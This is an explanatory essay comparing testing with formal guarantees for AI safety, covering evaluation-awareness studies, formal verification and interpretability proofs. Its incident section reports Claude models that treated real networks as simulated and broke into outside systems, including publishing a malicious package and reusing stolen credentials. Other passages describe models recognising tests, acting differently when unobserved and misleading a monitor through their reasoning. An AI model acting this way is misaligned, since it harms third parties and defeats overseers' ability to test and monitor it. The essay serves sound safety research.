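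In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than its predecessors. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on how well models notice tests without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly. The experiment did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

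More realistic tests are harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran ordinary programming tasks through it. When they showed models one of these transcripts beside a real one and asked which was the test, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time and most did worse than chance. But the models could still pick out the scenarios that mattered most, which gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models tested, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only where it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

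Testers often check whether a model mentions being tested. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned in writing first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. But the absence of such a mention is poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and could partly separate tests from real use from the numbers inside each network as it read a prompt. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no hint of this distinction.

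In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every mention of testing they could detect from the models' reasoning. The difference remained, at 7 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. This shows that a model can keep such a habit without mentioning testing, but it doesn't show how often models acquire one by themselves, because the researchers trained this one in.

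The best evidence that recognising a test affects a model's safety comes from experiments that alter this recognition directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested, then made it stronger or weaker. Weakening it in Qwen3 raised the share of harmful tasks the model carried out in realistic scenarios from 20.1 to 41.8 per cent, which means tests would make Qwen3 look safer than it is. Strengthening it in another model, QwQ, raised the share from 36.2 to 56.3 per cent, so tests would make that model look more dangerous than it is. The increase may have occurred because QwQ assumed that nothing it did was real.

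*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Anthropic's experiments, describes a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resembles the one for Qwen3. But interventions like these can disturb a model in other ways. Heidari and colleagues found that some strong interventions made a model return empty answers.

These studies weaken the case for relying on a clean test record, but they don't show that proofs would do better. A proof about a policy would cover both tests and real use, but someone would still have to produce one for a large language model.

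### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It described three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

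In all four cases, a Claude model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which it has to break into a fictional target and find secret information. The prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it broke into real systems.

The July search covered 141,006 runs, of which six led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but four of the six break-ins occurred in the same exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. The break-ins came from a few unusual situations, and a test that left those out could have found none, however many runs it included.

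Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions.

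Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without these signs. It abandoned that route completely only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

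A false belief about the network can't fully explain this behaviour. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew that judgement in September. UK AISI had meanwhile reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

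Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both problems it identified, biased reading of evidence and recklessness in pursuit of a task, but its checks before release didn't reveal how severe they could be. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

The tests also gave Anthropic little help in choosing between two versions of Mythos 5, one of them trained without some exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it more usable, and is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

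Dewey's expectation holds up fairly well here. The failures were informative, they came before an AI did extreme harm, and Anthropic turned them into new tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every harmful run the models correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake, so Anthropic is unsure how far the rates apply to real use. Even a model with a perfect record over 150 runs could have a failure rate of 2 per cent. The warning also came late. The earliest incident dates from January, but Anthropic noticed none of the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

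The incidents are also a real example of two layers failing for the same reason. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reviews records of what Claude has done, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. It had apparently been misled by statements in the reasoning that everything was simulated. Another layer, the filters against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its products, would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined in depth, but Anthropic had switched them off for these tests.

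Whether formal proof would have helped depends on what was being proved. Trying to prove from the actual settings that the test network had no route to the internet would probably have exposed the error. But a proof that Claude would do no harm on a sealed network would have relied on the prompt's false assumption that the network was sealed.

### What developers claim for their tests

Anthropic now describes building alignment tests that show how a model will typically behave in use as "an open research problem". It says that how to build tests that reliably find every failure before release is also unsolved, and expects this to get harder as models improve. It therefore doesn't rely only on checks before release, and has added monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

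In practice, tests are still the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, according to Li and colleagues, who cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. They want developers to publish a measure of how easily models recognise each test alongside its result. Heidari and colleagues mention one evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

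### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which no experiment can resolve. If people can tolerate one failure in a hundred runs and repair the damage, 300 representative trials may be enough, but MIRI and the GS AI researchers are concerned with failures that nobody could repair.

Auditing games can help to establish whether tests find the flaws that matter. In these games, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a game that compared ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose. Auditors would have to find about 300 planted flaws in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in a hundred. Even that result would cover only the kinds of flaw that people think of planting.

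Before each release, developers could forecast how often a model will do particular kinds of harm in real use, and later publish the forecast with the result. The case for testing would be much stronger if these forecasts held up for several generations of increasingly capable models, but severe surprises like those of 2026 weaken it.

Guarantees need a record of this kind too, because people learn whether a world model is accurate largely by observation. If the model may be wrong at no more than one step in a million, confirming this by direct trials again takes about three million steps without an error. With a good theory, the evidence can come from elsewhere. A bridge engineer can use what is known about steel and gravity without first observing thousands of similar bridges. There is no comparable evidence about how people will respond to a new and very capable AI.

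The fairest comparison would give two teams the same job, such as running part of a power grid in simulation, with one relying on tests and layered safeguards and the other on a formal guarantee. A third party would choose the conditions and count the failures. Formal assurance would probably do best where the underlying science is well established, and such trials would show how much of its advantage remains elsewhere.

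## Whether checking outputs can replace understanding the agent

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI think people often don't need to know how an AI reasons, because a plan that passes a good enough check is safe no matter what produced it. MIRI's researchers gave reasons to doubt this for very capable systems, even when every proof is valid.

### The case for relying on the check

Like Cole's factors, a proof can take far more work to find than to check. If a proof has 50 steps and the prover has ten options at each one, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A prover with no insight might have to try a large share of them, but a checker only has to confirm 50 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. A more capable prover shortens the search without requiring a more complex checker.

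The world model may also be simpler than the agent. Besides chess, Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of geometry, where Euclid's axioms are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. If the same is true of a chemical plant, people could inspect a description of the plant instead of the AI that runs it.

But simple rules don't guarantee short proofs. One pair of factors is enough to show that a number isn't prime. A proof that White can force checkmate in five moves has to cover every reply Black could make. With about 30 legal replies each time, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play, and a mate in ten would have about 20 trillion. Safety claims are more like the checkmate claim, because they cover everything that might happen. A good invariant can cover all the cases in a few lines, as it did for binary search, but there isn't always one.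 Checking therefore works best for systems that engineers have designed with a short proof in mind.

### The best of ten million plans

Even a perfect checker establishes only that a plan is safe in the model. Suppose the model and specification are so good that only one in a million plans that pass the check would do harm in reality. An operator who picked one of these plans at random would almost surely be fine, but people use a capable AI to find a plan that beats the others on some measure, such as cost or speed.

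If harmful plans score highest on that measure, the highest-scoring of N independently drawn plans is harmless only when all N are harmless, which has probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

| Passing plans compared | Chance that the best one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 1 million | 0.632 |
| 10 million | 0.99995 |

The check is equally accurate in every row. A tester who runs ten million trials might come across a rare failure, but a planner that compares ten million plans will choose it. A capable system can produce the same effect without comparing plans one by one, by reasoning directly to high-scoring plans.

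A more accurate check helps, but a larger search can cancel the improvement. The share of harmful plans among those that pass would have to fall to about one in a billion to bring the risk for the best of ten million plans down to 1 per cent. A search a thousand times as large would bring the risk back to 99.995 per cent.

The assumption about scores is extreme. If a plan's score were unrelated to harm, the best plan would have only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, however long the search. In general, the risk depends on how common harmful plans are among the very highest scorers. If they are a thousand times as common there as elsewhere, the risk is one in a thousand.

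A harmful plan can score highly because the model is wrong in the plan's favour. If a model of medicines leaves out a dangerous interaction between two drugs, the combination will look better than it is, and a search for the most effective treatment is more likely to select it. A harmful plan can also score highly because the planner has access to something that the model lacks. Layzell's algorithm, for example, could find its radio only because it tested its circuits on a physical board.

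The case for checking outputs is stronger when the planner has no information beyond the verifier's model, because the planner then can't deliberately use what the model omits. But it can still favour plans that score well because of the model's mistakes, and some of the most valuable plans will need knowledge that the model doesn't contain.

### When the specification becomes a target

The same problem affects specifications. People who can't define harm exactly may use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually rises and falls with harm. A city might judge its health policy by hospital admissions. In ordinary times, fewer admissions mean healthier people, but a planner told to minimise admissions could do so by closing the hospitals.

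This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart introduced in 1975. A common version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the law applies to safety specifications. They write that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable, especially for an AI that is good at planning. They cite formal studies, including one that Scott Garrabrant of MIRI co-wrote.

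Soares and Fallenstein had raised a similar problem in 2014. If programmers penalise an agent for manipulation and deception, they have to define both terms, and the agent then has an incentive to resist correction in ways the definitions don't cover. Soares and Fallenstein also thought it might be "quite difficult" to restrict what a superintelligent agent can do, since it may use hardware, software and other resources in ways nobody anticipated. This was one reason they wanted agents with no incentive to deceive.

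### Plans that nobody could check

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. His claim was about "pivotal acts", actions drastic enough to prevent another developer's AI from destroying the world soon afterwards.

1. An AI that is smarter than people in some domain considers options that they don't, so they can't go through all the possibilities themselves.
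2. Its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. They can't tell from an output whether its consequences will be good.
3. If people can't already carry out a pivotal act, the plan for one must draw on something the AI knows and they don't, if only that a certain series of actions has the desired result.
4. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything that those actions will do.

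Yudkowsky concluded that people cannot check any AI output powerful enough to be pivotal. He wrote that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI is "much weaker than humans in that domain".

This last remark isn't true of mathematics, where anyone who can multiply could confirm Cole's factors. The second step explains the difference, because whether a multiplication is correct doesn't depend on the physical world. For plans that do depend on it, a formal verifier changes the argument but doesn't refute it. The verifier can approve a plan only if the world model contains the facts that make the plan safe. If the AI has discovered one of these facts and nobody has added it to the model, the proof will fail and people will lose a good plan. If the AI proposes adding the fact, people have to decide whether it is true.

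Checking outputs can sometimes replace understanding the agent that produced them. Engineers can measure the strength of a new alloy they would never have thought of, so checking an answer can be easier than finding it for factual claims as well as proofs. It is much harder to test a claim about how a whole society will react to something unprecedented.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check such plans. But this shows only that an accurate model can exist, and it might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can audit. Yudkowsky's argument is also limited, because it is about one act that saves the world and doesn't rule out checking many less ambitious outputs.

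### How the safeguards change the calculation

Dalrymple and colleagues propose several measures that would reduce the pressure on the check, and each one changes a different part of the calculation.

A conservative model lowers the figure of one in a million. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" asks that the model include every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen, as the water tank model did by giving a range for each temperature rise. People are too complex to model both accurately and understandably, so the model would instead contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and a plan would have to be safe for all of them. If the model allows for everything that can happen, no plan that passes is harmful, however many plans are searched. Harm can still come from things the modellers didn't know about, such as the radio. A conservative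 model also rejects many harmless plans, which gives its users a reason to make it less conservative.

An AI may not look for the highest score if it can fully satisfy its specification. The GS AI paper doesn't allow a specification to contain an open-ended score, because an AI should be able to meet it completely and so "relieve optimisation pressure". An AI that needs only an acceptable plan can stop at the first one that passes. If it draws plans at random, the risk is one in a million again. A compromise is to draw at random from the top 1 per cent, where the risk is 10⁻⁶ / 0.01, or one in 10,000, even if every harmful plan is in that group. In practice, though, operators will often want the cheapest of the safe plans, and the AI can keep searching for savings long after it has met the safety specification.

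Narrow tasks weaken the link between harm and high scores. An AI that translates programs from one language to another should gain nothing from affecting the outside world, so translations that do harm there shouldn't score any better than others. But Layzell's task was narrow too, and his algorithm still used a nearby computer. So the task must limit the AI's means as well as its goal.

Shorter plans leave less time for the model to go wrong. If the one-in-a-million risk is for plans of 1,000 steps and is spread evenly over the steps, a ten-step plan has a risk of one in 100 million. The best of ten million ten-step plans is then harmful with probability 0.095 instead of 0.99995. But covering the original 1,000 steps takes a hundred plans chosen this way, which brings the risk back to 0.99995 unless people use the breaks between plans to correct the model or stop.

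### Proofs about what a network has learned

People would depend less on these safeguards if they knew why an AI had chosen a plan, because they could see whether the choice relied on something missing from the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such reasons by examining a trained network's weights to work out which algorithm it has learned.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this kind of understanding to write proofs. They trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each was a single-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only about 8,300 parameters. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all without any understanding of the network. This brute-force proof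 takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent.

To write shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues had to find out how the networks did the task. Each network weights the numbers in its input, with the weight growing by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one, and then copies the number with the most weight. Because of the way such a network combines its inputs, if it is right on all the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the others. This proof took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation took only around 2²¹ operations, but one of the better ones guaranteed only about 70 per cent and some guaranteed almost nothing.

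The guarantees got weaker because the explanation leaves out many small values in the network that look like noise. In practice the resulting errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it includes a reason why they cancel. If a hundred independent errors of size 1 are each equally likely to be positive or negative, their total is typically about 10 in size, but it could be as large as 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of the network separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that people could understand for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

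Explanations that matched a network more closely gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. But someone had to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A second network, called a crosscoder, learns to break down the activity in all the layers of the first into a common set of simpler features. The method then bounds the difference between the original network and this description one layer at a time. The error at each layer is at most the previous layer's error times the most that the layer can magnify it, plus any new error. If every layer can double an error, an error of 0.01 can grow to more than 10 after ten layers.

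The researchers also tried the method on a language model that writes simple children's stories. It has 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the networks that find the largest number. They obtained meaningful bounds within a single layer of one type, but not for the whole model. Much of the error came from interactions between features, which the researchers could reduce by training the crosscoder differently. Keeping only the strongest feature at each point then preserved about 60 per cent of a layer's performance, up from 10 per cent. The largest AI systems have trillions of parameters, so a proof for one of them is still a long way off.

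Interpretability without proofs has also done best on small problems. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the strongest evidence for it comes from fairly well-defined behaviours, such as continuing a repeated pattern. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted the results no better than agents that had only read the transcript. At present, such tools may add little to what people can learn from outputs.

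### Explanations that only an algorithm can read

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work and which Christiano now leads, has based its research on this idea. ARC has described its aim as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

A heuristic explanation, in ARC's sense, is an account of a network's structure that lets an algorithm estimate how the network will behave. The algorithm treats the parts of the network as independent unless there is a reason not to. Unlike a proof, the estimate can be wrong, but making it doesn't require assuming that every small error points in the worst direction.

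The algorithm must never assume that a network will behave on new inputs as it did on old ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a network's known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. A tester would estimate the average at 1. ARC's algorithm would count those 100 results but still assume an average of 0 for all other inputs. If each input is 30 binary digits, it would estimate the overall average at 100 / 2³⁰, or about one in ten million, until it had an explanation of why the output is always 1. This seems perverse in an ordinary case, but it has the advantage that good behaviour in tests can never by itself make a network look safe.

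Knowing a system's structure can also make it possible to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials to show this, but an algorithm that estimates each condition separately needs only about three million. Fault trees rely on the same reasoning, except that engineers have to understand the system themselves. ARC expects that an explanation of a neural network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. So even if ARC succeeds, MIRI won't get quite what it asked for, because people would have an algorithm that could account for the agent's behaviour but might still not know why the agent behaves as it does.

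The most complete results so far are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks with random parameters. Their algorithm calculates how each layer changes the averages and correlations of the inputs, without running any input through the network. On networks with four hidden layers and about 330,000 parameters, it was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. They also proved that for networks of a fixed depth, it beats sampling once the layers are wide enough. The proof covers the average over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular network. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms.

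Training gives a network structure that the algorithm would need to account for. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It hopes to build the explanation during training, as the structure forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC admits that there isn't yet "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

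Looking inside the AI doesn't remove the need for a specification, either. The same researcher says ARC needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, and calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC also hopes to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, which would directly address the worry about plans that pass a check, but nobody has yet managed to state this idea as a precise conjecture.

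ARC wants to train an AI until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small, which would make the estimate a target and expose it to Goodhart's law. Yudkowsky had warned in the MIRI essay that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. ARC answers that the estimate has to be robust enough to withstand this pressure. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises a related difficulty. A method that explains only a model's training performance could miss a hidden intention to misbehave later, because that intention may not affect the performance. In a later comment, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that in 2026 it had much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

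In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, and he puts the chance of this below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

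### Experiments that could decide the question

Researchers could measure how search affects a checked output by using two simulations of the same system, such as a chemical plant, one much more detailed than the other. A verifier would approve plans using the simpler simulation, and the researchers would run the approved plans in the detailed one and count how many did harm. They would repeat the experiment with increasing amounts of search. If the share of harmful plans stayed level, harm would have little to do with high scores in that system, and people could rely on the check. If the share rose steeply, researchers could test how far conservative models, limits on optimisation and shorter plans reduced it. Since even the detailed simulation leaves things out, some of these trials should use physical equipment, as Layzell's did.

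A single counterexample would refute Yudkowsky's claim that no pivotal output is checkable. Verified software that protected essential infrastructure from AI attacks might be a candidate, if people could write its specification and audit its assumptions. He would probably reply that such software wouldn't be enough to stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, so the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as pivotal.

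The next milestone for interpretability would be a meaningful bound on the behaviour of a whole trained language model, even a small one. For ARC, it would be an estimate that beats sampling on a trained network and correctly predicts a rare failure before anyone has seen it. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

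## Whether models, specifications and proofs can be had for real AI systems

Dewey doubted that a finished theory of good reasoning would apply to the AI systems people actually build. The same doubt applies to guaranteed safe AI, because every guarantee needs a proof, a world model and a specification that fit a real system. But guaranteed safe AI starts from a better position than HRAD did, because engineers have long used formal verification to keep faults out of real software, whereas Dewey found no case of anyone using HRAD's axioms to fix a problem in an AI system. AI has also recently made proofs much easier to produce. It has helped less with models and specifications, especially those that have to describe living things or human behaviour.

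### The price of a proof

The usual benchmark for how much work verification takes is seL4, the operating-system kernel that withstood DARPA's attackers. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proof effort has grown faster than system size. CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

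Finding proofs takes most of the effort in formal verification, and AI can now do this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on 12,504 formal specifications, asking for a program and a proof that it met the specification. ARIA reports that the models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic prover, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the user usually has to supply more of the proof.

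A success rate of 27 per cent would be terrible for ordinary code, but it is less of a problem here because the checker exposes every failure and the model can try again. If its attempts at a task were independent, it would succeed at least once in ten tries 96 per cent of the time. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, so repetition helps less than that, but a failed attempt still only wastes computing time and doesn't let a faulty program through.

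By late 2026 AI systems were writing proofs on a scale no human team had attempted. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work went beyond transcription, since Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for one of the theorems involved and had to take another route.

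A month later the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a series of checks on the day it was released. One independently written program checked the full exported proof in under 28 minutes.

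Dewey worried that a finished theory might need too much computing power to be useful. This is now much less of a concern for proofs about mathematics and well-defined programs, although software poses its own difficulties because its requirements change and its behaviour depends on the machine that runs it.

### The part that people still had to check

The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, and the way it did so shows what cheap proofs leave for people to do. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions:

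1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The library compiles without errors.
3. The library proves that statement and not some other one.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers dealt with the last three. The third matters because a familiar term could be redefined somewhere in a library of 17 million lines, and the theorem proved would then not be the one its name suggests. The community therefore put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved.

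For the fourth condition, several checkers checked the proof. Relying on only one would have been risky. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean had contained a soundness bug, an error that can let a false proof through, and that AI systems may exploit such errors. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. These formal proofs are relative to set theory, so they still require trust in it, as Fallenstein and Kumar's proof system did.

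In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena points out that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

The first condition was the only one that needed human judgement about meaning. The Riemann hypothesis had a great advantage here because mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what it says, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal version. A safety theorem has the form "in the model W, the system violates the specification S with probability at most p". To vet that statement, somebody has to vet W and S, and hospitals and electricity markets have no library of formal definitions comparable to Lean's Mathlib. W and S might also be longer than the system itself and open to endless argument.

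Even simple specifications can omit something important. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) describes how a team at the Lean Focused Research Organization used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This guarantee is valuable, but on its own it doesn't rule out a program that leaves every file unchanged. The omission is easy to see here because everybody knows that compression is supposed to make files smaller. Gaps in a specification for a power grid would be much harder to spot.

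### Proofs about neural networks

An AI's plan or program can often be written in a form that people know how to verify, but a trained network is harder to verify. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, was an important early step. The paper studied prototype networks, each with 300 internal units and about 13,000 parameters, that advise drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its method could prove, for example, that within certain ranges of distance and speed, a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

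Each unit in such a network either passes on the value it receives or outputs zero. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a verifier can't check them all. Katz and colleagues' tool splits the problem into cases only where it has to. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

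Later tools save work by calculating a range for each unit, but the ranges can be far too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each output x unchanged, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each output has to allow for anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and checking each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each further split narrows it more but adds work, and a real network has thousands of inputs to split.

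These methods can prove undemanding properties of fairly large networks. By 2022 the annual competition for verification tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The standard property is local robustness, which means that no change smaller than a given size alters the label the network gives to one particular picture. A proof of this doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network will work well on a different picture.

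Researchers can verify modest properties of large networks, but they can verify the properties that matter to engineers only in small ones. Nobody has verified a large language model for anything like harmlessness, partly because of the model's size and partly because harm depends on a model's effects in the world as well as its outputs. Even if a network on one aircraft always warns of another approaching, proving that they won't collide also requires a model of how both aircraft fly.

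### A valid proof with the wrong number

Verifiers of systems that act over time increasingly rely on certificates that a neural network can find and a small program can check. Ammann expects these certificates to be important for physical systems with learned controllers. ARIA has funded a University of Birmingham project on one type, the supermartingale certificate. A small example shows how powerful such a certificate is and how much it depends on the model.

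A robot works on a very long platform and starts 20 paces from the edge. According to the model, each move takes it one pace further from the edge with probability 2/3 and one pace closer with probability 1/3. The robot never stops, so nobody can check its runs one by one. Instead, let x be its distance from the edge and let V = (1/2)ˣ. At the edge, V is 1. Anywhere else, the average value of V after the next move is

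(2/3)(1/2)ˣ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ˣ⁻¹ = (1/2)ˣ,

which is what it was before. V starts at (1/2)²⁰ and its average never rises. If the robot reached the edge with a probability greater than (1/2)²⁰, those runs alone would push the average above its starting value. The chance that the robot ever reaches the edge is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. One line of algebra covers an unlimited number of moves.

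Now suppose that the model is slightly wrong about the floor, and that the robot moves away from the edge a little less often.

| Real chance of moving away | Chance of ever reaching the edge |
|---|---|
| 0.667 | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 0.65 | 1 in 238,000 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.55 | 1 in 55 |
| 0.50 | Certain |

The algebra is equally correct in every row, so someone has to observe the robot to find out which row it is in, however much theorem proving improves.

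The model is still useful because it lets engineers conclude more from the same observations. If they record 10,000 moves and two-thirds are away from the edge, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the real chance of moving away is at least about 0.659. That puts the risk of ever reaching the edge below about two in a million. To show this by direct trials, they would need about one and a half million runs without a fall, and every run would have to go on for ever. But the calculation assumes that the moves are independent and that the floor never changes. If someone spills water on the floor, the 10,000 observations no longer support the estimate.

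### Where verified software has failed

The best evidence on whether models and specifications can be good enough comes from verified programs in use. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three systems that let several computers work together reliably, each with a machine-checked proof. It found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

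Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they generated random programs and compared the results from different compilers. They found errors in every compiler they tested. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not cover, and after about six years of computing time they had found no case in which the verified part translated a program wrongly. Other compilers had many errors in the corresponding part.

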